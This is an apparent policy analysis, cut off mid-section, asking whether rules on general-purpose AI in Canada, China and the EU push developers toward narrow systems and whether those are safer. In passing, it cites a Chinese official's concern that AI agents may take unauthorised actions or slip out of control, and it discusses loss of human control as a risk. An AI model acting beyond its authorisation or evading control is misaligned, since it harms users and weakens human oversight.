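# Do rules on general-purpose AI models push developers toward narrow systems, and are narrow systems safer?

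## What counts as a narrow system, and how a rule could favour one

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is an AI model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. A narrow system does, or is allowed to do, only one task or a small set of related ones. Several governments now put heavier duties on general-purpose models, or on AI services open to the public, than on tools for a single job. Some researchers hope that, as a side effect, developers will turn to narrow tools and that these will do less harm.

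The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons industry committee on 5 February 2024 that more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build specialised ones. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which contained an AI act and never became law. Proposed amendments had added general-purpose systems to the bill's categories, and the MP Rick Perkins asked whether that went too far. A company in his district was training an AI to tell scallops from surf clams, which he saw as purely a matter of business efficiency. Bengio replied that the amendments did not go too far, because general-purpose systems "could be the most dangerous if misused" and their harms are the hardest to foresee (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). He said a language model that has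 become specialised, and knows only about some specific questions, is "much more innocuous".

That answer contains two claims, that heavier duties on general systems change what developers build and that the specialised products do less harm. Either could be true without the other. Developers might respond to a rule by building narrow tools that are just as easy to misuse, or narrow tools might be far safer while no existing rule is strong enough to make anyone switch. Todd Bailey, another witness before the committee, disputed the claim about safety. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he called the focus on general-purpose technology "a little bit misguided", because smaller models can cause some of the same harms and perhaps worse ones.

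### Models, systems and computing power

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI. It also distinguishes models from systems. A model, such as GPT-5, is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A system, such as ChatGPT, combines one or more models with other parts, like a chat window, content filters and web access. A legislature can attach duties to either, and its choice matters to a developer who wants to avoid those duties.

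Developers make a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text, images or other data. In fine-tuning, developers then train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Laws use it as a rough measure of a model's power, and developers can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

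A compute threshold is a poor measure of breadth, though, because it catches models based on their size. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a six-dimension definition that includes both scale and variety of tasks as distinguishing features. Most large models are general, but a compute threshold would also catch a large enough single-purpose model and miss a small general one.

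There is also no agreed border between general and narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to jobs like finding binding sites or designing peptides. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an earlier scheme that classes protein structure prediction as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 to 5 instead of using two categories. Level 1 is mastery of one task, such as a single game. Level 2 is a family of closely related tasks, level 3 is several different domains, and level 5 is everything a human mind can do. A scale like that seems to describe the technology more accurately, but a statute has to set a cutoff, and developers near it will have reason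 to argue about which side they are on.

### Three ways to be narrow

A system is narrow by training if its developer trained it from the start only on data for one task, so it never learned anything else. Perkins's shellfish sorter would qualify if the company trained it only on pictures of shellfish.

A system is narrow by modification if someone made it from a general-purpose model, by training the model further or removing some of its abilities. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general-purpose model on many radiological images until it is useful for reading scans.

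A system is narrow by deployment if it is a general-purpose model offered through a product that permits only one use. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, is often another company's general-purpose model with instructions to discuss orders and refunds, and that model still has all its other abilities.

Bengio's remark to the committee was about modifying a model, and the reassuring part ("doesn't know everything about the world") holds only if the model's other abilities are gone. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that. It adds skill at the chosen task, but the scan reader may still be able to write software or discuss chemistry if someone finds a way to elicit those abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that today's domain-specific models are typically fine-tuned general ones, with some notable exceptions.

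Training a model only on the narrow task may sometimes fail. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network must decide whether certain positions in a string of ones and zeros hold an odd or an even number of ones. The hard version covers 16 positions and breaks down into four easy versions of 4 positions each. When the networks were trained on the easy versions alongside the hard one, 27 of 40 learned the hard one within two billion examples. When they were trained on the hard version alone, none of the 40 did. The networks had apparently built the answer from parts they learned on the easy puzzles. Michaud and colleagues admit that the puzzle is contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars work without broad training in text. But for some skills, a developer who wants a strong narrow tool may have to start from a broader model, and then a rule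 that discourages the broad model also takes away the starting point for the narrow one.

The wording of a law determines which of the three kinds of narrowness qualifies for lighter treatment. Restricting a product to one use is usually the cheapest, since it needs no new training. If that is enough to qualify (China's filing system for public generative AI has a lighter track for products that call an already filed model), a developer has little reason to do more. The rule would then produce many narrow products built on the same general models.

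### Breadth and agency

People often talk as if general systems were the ones that act by themselves and narrow systems were passive tools. The two properties are separate. An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, with little human direction, and it can do that in one domain or in many. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and generality on separate scales, with higher numbers for more of each:

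| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

These are raters' judgements about systems that are now old, so a one-point difference is not reliable evidence. Still, the system rated most autonomous of the four is a car that can only drive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise classes self-driving cars as narrow.

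Other definitions combine generality and agency. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describes AI agents as general-purpose systems that act with little or no human oversight, which excludes narrow agents. Bengio's research has since focused on agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, all at once. They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps its intelligence but has no goals and very limited means to act. In the Canadian testimony, the remedy was instead to limit what the system knows.

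Breadth and autonomy may still be linked in practice. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a system needs a broad range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, so humans might be less likely to lose control in a world of narrow tools. They call this one of the more imaginative reasons for wanting narrow AI, and they did not test it. Meta's Diplomacy player and the agents built from narrow parts are better evidence on this point than any definition.

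### The developer's choice

Back to incentives. Suppose a developer can build either a general product or a narrow one. Let P be the profit from a product before any compliance costs and C the cost of complying with the rules on it. The developer picks the narrow product when

P(narrow) − C(narrow) > P(general) − C(general)

which rearranges to

C(general) − C(narrow) > P(general) − P(narrow).

The rule shifts a developer's choice to the narrow product only if the extra compliance cost of building a general one exceeds the extra profit it would earn before compliance costs.

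The same rule can change one developer's choice and not another's, depending on how much more the general product would earn. In an invented example, compliance costs 1.0 million euros for the general product and 0.2 million for the narrow one, a difference of 0.8 million. If the general product would earn 20 million more before compliance costs, the developer still builds it and is 19.2 million ahead. If it would earn only 0.5 million more, the narrow product is more profitable by 0.3 million.

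If both compliance bills rose by 10 million euros, to 11.0 and 10.2 million, the difference would still be 0.8 million. Neither company would change its choice, unless the bills took all its profit, in which case it would build nothing. The choice between products therefore depends on the difference between the two bills, not their size. A mild law that burdens one product more can shift the mix of products even where a strict law that burdens both equally would not.

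Rules can also push developers toward general-purpose systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that policymakers developed many of their regulatory tools in response to worries about task-specific AI. A narrow tool for screening job applicants may therefore carry its own duties. If compliance cost 1.5 million euros for that tool and 1.0 million for a general product, the law would favour the general product. The EU's rules on general-purpose models and on high-risk uses could have this effect.

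A rule also has no effect if the narrow product was already the more profitable one, because the developer would have built it anyway. Perkins's shellfish company is presumably in this position, and Bengio told the committee that most applications in business, science and medicine call for a very specialised system. A rule changes a developer's decision only when the general product would otherwise be more profitable, but by less than the extra cost of compliance.

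That window looks small for the biggest developers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that spends this much must expect returns far larger than a compliance bill of about a million. The window is wider for small firms that were nearly indifferent between general and narrow systems. It would widen for everyone if the rule could delay or block a system. In the same testimony, Bengio wanted to require permits for further development and deployment of the most capable systems, and waiting a year for a permit, or never getting one, could cost a developer more than any amount of paperwork.

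### What else a developer can do

A developer has more options than the two products the inequality compares. The simplest is to pay the cost of complying and keep selling a general model. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is one way to demonstrate compliance, and TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories.

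A developer can also stay under a threshold. The best evidence on how firms do this comes from French labour law. Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and spend a minimum share of its revenue on training, among other obligations (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, 2021). Their full study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found a sharp fall in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold and estimated the loss of innovation across the economy at about 5.4%. A firm with 49 employees has less reason to innovate if success would make it grow into the rules. By analogy, an AI developer close to a compute threshold might train a slightly smaller model that is just as general.

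A developer can also build on someone else's model and leave the heavier duties with its maker. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models such a partnership. In the simplest version, the maker of a general model invests in safety, a specialist adapts the model and invests more, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, slightly below what the product would have reached without a rule, the maker can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must still bring the product up to the minimum and revenue hardly drops. The product ends up less safe than with no rule. In one numerical example with three specialists, this happened to two of the three products, and adding a minimum for the general model's maker prevented it. The paper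 takes the division of labour as given, so it doesn't show whether a rule pushes developers toward narrow systems. It does suggest that narrow products built on a general model can become less safe if the law regulates only the products.

The last option is to withhold the product from that market. *AI regulation*, a legal analysis of the contest between governments and technology companies, describes firms that adapt their products, look for a jurisdiction with easier rules, or leave the market. Withholding a general model from one country does not make it any narrower elsewhere.

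### What would show a real push

Suppose a company drops its general model and brings out a narrow tool. Did the rule do it?

Timing is the easiest thing to check. The change should come after the rule, or at least after a serious draft that the company could see coming. Timing can disprove that the rule caused the change but can't prove it, because costs and competition change over the same months. Bailey's testimony offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on any law, which is that innovation shifts toward smaller models when models get too big and expensive, and small language models do better at targeted tasks.

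A comparison group can show whether the rule caused developers to go narrow. If developers of similar size, with the same costs but outside the rule's reach, went narrow at the same rate, then the rule explains little of the shift. The French economists had a good comparison because there are many firms just below and just above 50 employees, and they are otherwise much alike. There are few developers of general-purpose models, and the large ones sell nearly everywhere, so the best available comparison will often be one company's conduct in two jurisdictions.

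Developers' own explanations are also evidence, but they need some care, because companies have an incentive to blame a rule they are lobbying against, or to keep quiet about it if they want a regulator's goodwill. Statements to investors deserve more trust than press releases because a company can be sued for misleading investors. If a company explains its retreat from general models by the cost of training and never mentions regulation, that counts against the rule as the cause, even when the timing fits.

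## China's filing system for public generative AI

In China, a company must take a chatbot or image generator through a government review before opening it to the public. The rules for this are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and six other agencies backed the measures. The Administration regularly announces how many services have completed the full review, called filing, and how many products have completed a lighter procedure, called registration. Neither procedure depends on how many tasks a model can do, so a rising share of registrations does not by itself show that developers are moving to narrow products to escape the heavier duties.

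### Who has to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. An official question-and-answer text on the measures, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, defines generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate such content. This definition doesn't depend on how broad a model is, so it includes a model that only draws company logos as well as one that writes essays, code and legal advice.

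Article 17 adds a duty to file for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this phrase covers nearly all generative AI that the public can use. The translation comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who reviewed the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed Chinese lawyers with experience of the filing process.

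The regulators spelled out the exemption only after public comments on a draft of April 2023. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun wrote in *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) that it greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model and eased the worries of companies that wanted generative AI only to make their own staff more productive. The final text also softened the penalties by dropping the draft's fines, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first press for a correction, and they suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. A suspension could easily hurt a consumer app more than a fine would.

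Some invented products show where the lines fall:

| Product | Procedure |
|---|---|
| General chatbot on the company's own model, open to the public | Filing |
| Mathematics tutor on the company's own model, open to the public | Filing |
| Mathematics tutor that calls another company's filed model, open to the public | Registration |
| General model that only a bank's own staff can use | Neither |

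The chatbot and the first tutor face the same procedure, although the chatbot is far broader, so C(general) − C(narrow) in the developer's inequality is about zero for that pair. The extra burden comes from offering the product to the public and from using a model that nobody has filed yet. The EU's thresholds, by contrast, are at least based on compute, which is usually higher for more general models.

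### How filing works

Bit Wise's sources contradicted each other on some details, and a common complaint was that the procedure kept changing. The sequence in mid-2024 was roughly this:

1. The company enters its algorithm in an older registry, which regulators set up in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. This is largely a formality.
2. For a public product, the company then prepares the full filing. It tests its model and writes a security self-assessment. To this it adds a service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
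3. The company creates test accounts so that the provincial internet regulator can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that outside agencies now do this testing.
4. If the regulator dislikes how the model behaves, the company fine-tunes it and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the regulator is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the service can go online. The regulator seems to stay in touch with the company afterwards.

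The security requirements have a technical document of their own, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024.

All the insiders Bit Wise talked to expected content to be the main concern in these tests. The measures require chatbot output to represent "core socialist values", and a chatbot that will discuss anything gives a tester more chances to draw out a forbidden answer than a tool that only writes product descriptions. Breadth may therefore make filing harder by requiring extra rounds of adjustment. This is an inference from how the tests work, and Bit Wise does not compare broad and narrow products to confirm it.

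Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned filing into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise concludes that regulators get access before launch and can keep a product offline. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and apply again, though some companies may have to keep doing so for a long time.

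Judging by these interviews, the burden of filing is mostly delay and rework. A review typically takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the registry by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. For a startup whose rivals release new models every few months, that delay could matter more than the paperwork. One lawyer complained that companies would "inevitably be confused" by having more than one security assessment system. The head of the regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, implicitly acknowledged the burden in August 2024, when he promised to streamline filing and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises". Another lawyer said the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for higher-risk models.

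### The lighter track

Registration is for applications that directly call an already filed model, through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or by other means. Local offices handle registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). An app already online should display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

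Qian puts the review time for such deployments at two to three months. The lighter track therefore saves up to about two months at the slow end of the two ranges and no time at the fast end. It presumably also saves a company much of the work of testing and adjusting a model, since the model's maker has already done it.

Qian's analysis treats companies that fine-tune an open-source model as developing a model, like those that train one from scratch. Companies that use an open model without modifying it, or use a Chinese model through its API, are deploying one. If local regulators draw the same line, the system gives a company a reason not to make its model narrower. Suppose a company wants to sell a legal assistant. If it fine-tunes an open model on Chinese case law, perhaps removing other abilities along the way, it has a new model and must go through the heavier filing procedure. If it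 leaves the general model unchanged and adds an instruction to discuss only legal questions, it can use the lighter registration procedure.

The filing system also favours building products on a general model, because fewer models need filing. A company with ten specialised products could train and file ten separate models, or it could file one general model and register the ten products that call it. Updates don't seem to require much extra filing, since Qian notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry. One filing can therefore support several generations of a general model and everything built on it.

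### What the counts show

The regulator had accepted only 64 filings by December 2023 (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). Both tracks have grown quickly since then. The table's 2024 row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and its 2025 row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures for May and June 2026 come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for July and August come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The last row comes from the regulator's notice, and the row for January to April was calculated by subtracting the published totals.

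| Period | New filings | New registrations | Registrations as a share of new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 105 | 31% |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 43% |
| January–April 2026 | 120 | 95 | 44% |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 36% |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 52% |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 63% |

The 105 registrations for 2024 are the total up to the end of that year. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. In the first ten months of 2026, 520 of the 1,017 new entries (51%) were registrations.

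The share of registrations is clearly higher than it was, but it has not risen steadily. It fell in May and June, and part of the later jump may reflect when local offices happened to finish a batch. One large announcement can change a two-month figure considerably. Beijing alone announced 106 new registrations on 19 November 2026, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), while three Shanghai notices from the same autumn listed 4, 13 and 5. The same season a year earlier is a fairer comparison. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) gives 73 new filings and 35 new registrations for the batch that ended on 1 November 2025, so registrations made up 32% of the total. A year later, that share had nearly doubled.

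So more products now run on models that somebody else has filed, or that the same company filed earlier. This does not show that more systems are narrow by training. A registered app is at most narrow by deployment, and it may not be narrow at all, because a general assistant that calls DeepSeek's model can register too. Meanwhile, some of the filed services are quite specialised models. One of Qian's examples is CivilGPT, Tongji University's model for civil engineering. It is filed in the same system as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, two general models named in Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Using the registration share to measure narrowness would therefore count the general assistant as narrow and CivilGPT as general.

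New filings also kept rising as the lighter track became popular, from 73 in autumn 2025 to 133 in autumn 2026. If the heavier procedure were driving companies away from making their own models, new filings should have slowed. They might have grown even faster without the burden, but there is no way to tell from the counts.

Cheap, capable models could have produced the same trend without any rule. A company that can download a good model, or call one cheaply, has less reason to train its own. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Qian sees a surge of new deployments about three months later and a surge of newly developed models about six months later. Allowing for review times, both fit a rush to use or match R1. The regulator also described the two tracks in much the same words in autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, and an unchanged rule can't by itself explain why the share doubled.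 Enforcement may have changed, though. If local offices pressed apps that were already online to register, the count would rise without anyone building anything new.

The missing piece is a comparison group, such as a country with access to the same cheap models and no filing system.

### Two studies of what companies build

The number of entries on each track shows little about what the products do. Two studies sorted the records to find out, and their results seem at first to disagree.

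*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, combined all the generative AI records available in April 2025. They covered 3,739 tools, from major language models to programs that generate product pictures for online shops. An analyst had DeepSeek's model assign each tool to a single category, then checked a sample of 500. The checks went "fairly well", in the analyst's words, but not perfectly, and the data probably contain some duplicates. The largest categories were multimedia, with 1,114 tools, and general-purpose AI, with 939. Trivium treats both as foundational and puts their combined share at 54%, though the figures work out at 54.9%. On this reading, Chinese companies were still competing over core technology and had hardly begun on specialised applications.

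But that 54% is a poor measure of how general the tools are. The multimedia category includes face-swapping, noise reduction and voice-changing apps. Trivium calls the category cross-sector because each of these apps serves many industries, but most of them do a single job. Only the 939 general-purpose tools, a quarter of the total, are close to "general" in the sense used here, and even they include translators.

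Also, only 505 of the 3,739 records come from the newer system for generative AI services. The other 3,234 come from the older registry's section for "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter media. Entering the older registry is mostly a formality, so the mix of tools there is weak evidence of how companies respond to the newer system's heavier review.

Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, building partly on Trivium's data, and found that only a minority of leading developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, concentrate on large general text models. Alibaba has filings across general technology, business software, commerce and media, with an emphasis on online retail. Tencent leans toward entertainment. Smaller startups often choose general models or a single field such as healthcare or finance. Many companies offer products for video, images or audio, and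 virtual presenters for livestreamed shopping are especially common.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. A video generator counts as foundational technology in Trivium's study and as specialisation in Qian's. The studies also cover different groups. Trivium describes the whole field, while this part of Qian's analysis looks at the frontier developers. A company can easily make both narrow applications and general models. Alibaba had 66 entries in Trivium's data, including a customer-service chatbot for its Tmall shopping site and a tool that writes minutes of video meetings, and it also makes Qwen, one of China's best-known general models. DeepSeek had three entries. Trivium China points out that such counts mostly reflect how many apps and subsidiaries a company has.

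Neither study attributes specialisation to the burden of filing. Qian attributes it to commercial value, because companies with large existing platforms build AI for the customers they already have. Trivium's analyst expected competition to move from general models to applications as the leading general-model developers pulled ahead, and predicted that the records would then show a surge in sector-specific tools. The growth in registrations during 2026 fits that forecast reasonably well. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a similar case in 2023, complaining that the country needed a million AI applications but not "100 large models".

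Trivium's study found that 971 tools in the registry have "large model" in their names. The analyst suspected that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek's model, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. If that is right, many of the specialised entries in the registry are narrow products built on general models, which may well have kept their other abilities.

### What never reaches the registry

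The main gap in the public list is abandoned projects, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. The list omits companies that gave up and those that never began because they expected a long review, yet these are the developers whose behaviour the rule would have changed. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that the country had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed filing. The other 55% had not necessarily been abandoned, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch, and others were perhaps still waiting, as Bit Wise notes.

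Model updates are also hard to see in the filing records. The records track families of models, so a company could make its flagship much more general, or much more specialised, without adding an entry. Qian interprets the slowdown in leading developers' new filings during 2025 as a sign that they were improving existing models.

The registry excludes internal business tools, non-public research and services offered only abroad. This could bias the evidence in either direction, because the records would omit both specialised tools that companies build for single clients to avoid the review, which is the shift the hypothesis predicts, and unrestricted general models that companies install in their offices. 01.AI turned to business services in early 2025, mainly using DeepSeek's model to build other companies' workflows, and much of that work would not have appeared in the registry.

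### Rewards for filing, and the pull toward business customers

Dozens of cities in the five provinces that dominate Chinese AI pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, according to Qian. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The top reward is more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Many local governments cite the number of models in their area as a sign of innovation, which gives them a reason to bid against each other for filings.

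A reward of this size can exceed the cost of compliance. In an invented case, if delay, paperwork and retuning cost a company 1.5 million yuan and its city pays 2 million for a completed filing, the company gains half a million. If a city rewards filed models but not registered apps, it encourages companies to develop a model rather than call someone else's, which is the opposite of the review's effect. The rewards don't favour general models, since specialised ones qualify too. Hangzhou is an exception, offering 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), which could make a small company more ambitious.

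The rewards also make the number of filings less reliable as evidence. A company may file a lightly modified model mainly to collect the money, or choose a city because it pays more. For this reason, Qian warns against treating the number of filings as a measure of innovation. The same caution applies to using it to measure the burden the rules place on developers.

The system exempts non-public use. Bit Wise raises the possibility that, because the hurdles are much higher for consumer products, some companies will concentrate on business customers or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. Some industry insiders said that regulators interpret "public-facing" broadly enough to cover certain products intended only for businesses, which would reduce the advantage of focusing on business customers.

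The data so far provide little evidence of a shift toward business products. Almost all leading developers in Qian's records divide their products fairly evenly between businesses and consumers. The true share of business products is probably higher, because the records leave out tools built for a single company, but it would be higher even without a shift.

Even if the shift is real, it changes who can use the model. A model that a bank gives only to its staff can still be a general one. Restricting access may make it somewhat safer, since anonymous members of the public can't reach it and the employer can watch how employees use it. But a developer could get that safety gain without making the model narrower.

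### The 2026 policy on agents

The Interim Measures deal with generated content. They give only limited guidance on autonomous agents, as Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, notes in *China's new AI rules*. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator and two other national agencies published a policy on agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

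The policy tells developers to separate decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. This is closer to the concerns about agency in the AI safety literature than anything in the 2023 rules. The policy doesn't try to discourage agents, though. The same official cited a national target of more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

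Point 11 of the policy, as translated in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, sets tiers by where an agent works and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms. Geopolitechs expects the cost of entering a market to depend increasingly on the risk of the setting. A general office agent might need little more than user authorisation, privacy protection and activity logs, while a medical diagnosis assistant or a financial risk-control agent would probably need far stricter testing, certification and auditing.

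A developer choosing between those products would face heavier duties on the narrower one. This may be justified, since a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a scheduling error, but it is the reverse of the incentive Bengio described to the Canadian committee. The policy doesn't favour specialised models in other ways either. It calls for both better general-purpose foundation models and more specialised industry models in the same sentence.

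None of these tiers is a detailed rule yet. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the document as "high-level opinions" that prepare for a framework. Regulators still have to decide which uses count as sensitive and how to treat a general office agent that someone uses to approve loans.

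## The EU's rules on general-purpose models and on high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike China's filing system, it regulates models because they are general, so it is a closer test of what Bengio told the Canadian committee. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties whatever customers do with it, and more if the model is very powerful. A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act calls these systems high-risk, and many are narrow tools. The Act can therefore make either general-purpose models or narrow tools the more expensive product to sell.

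### Two tiers of duties for models

Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm to public health, security or society. Their makers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The risks they must address include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

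The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", which a developer can't easily check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a numerical test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech), images from text, or video from text.

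Developers use roughly 10^23 floating-point operations to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. Compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold reflects both. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now. It added the condition about output because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

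The Act's upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished.

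The company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The company can't use good safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier, because the Commission treats them as part of what the tier requires. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

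### The exemption for narrow models

The compute test is only an indication. A model that passes it but can competently do only a narrow set of tasks is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission gives examples of models that a developer has trained for one purpose with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| Purpose of the model | Meets the compute and output test? | General-purpose model? |
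|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling the weather | No | No |

The answers in the last column hold only if the model can't do much else. The exception also applies in reverse, so an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose. On paper, the exception addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds as a measure of breadth. The upper tier contains only general-purpose models, so a chess model trained with 10^26 FLOP should also fall outside it, although the Commission's examples go no higher than 10^24 FLOP.

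EU law therefore rewards developers for making models narrow, but it matters how a model became narrow. All of the examples are models made narrow by their training.

Deploying a general-purpose model only in a narrow product doesn't exempt its maker from the EU's rules on such models. If a company builds its own general-purpose model into a chatbot or a mobile app, the Commission considers the model to be on the market. Internal use can also count as placing the model on the market, if the process it is used in is essential for a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. In China, by contrast, a bank can use a general model internally without any filing.

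The rules are less clear about general models that are later made narrow. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so fine-tuning doesn't create a new model under the rules. A company that trained a general model and then removed most of its abilities before release could argue that the released version does only one thing, but none of the examples covers that case. The company would presumably have to show that the other abilities were gone, which is harder than showing that nobody ever trained them.

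The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has reserved the right to update the guidelines as technology changes, but in May 2026 their download page still listed only the July 2025 version.

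### Adapting another company's model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model could in principle become responsible for a new model. The Commission decided that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

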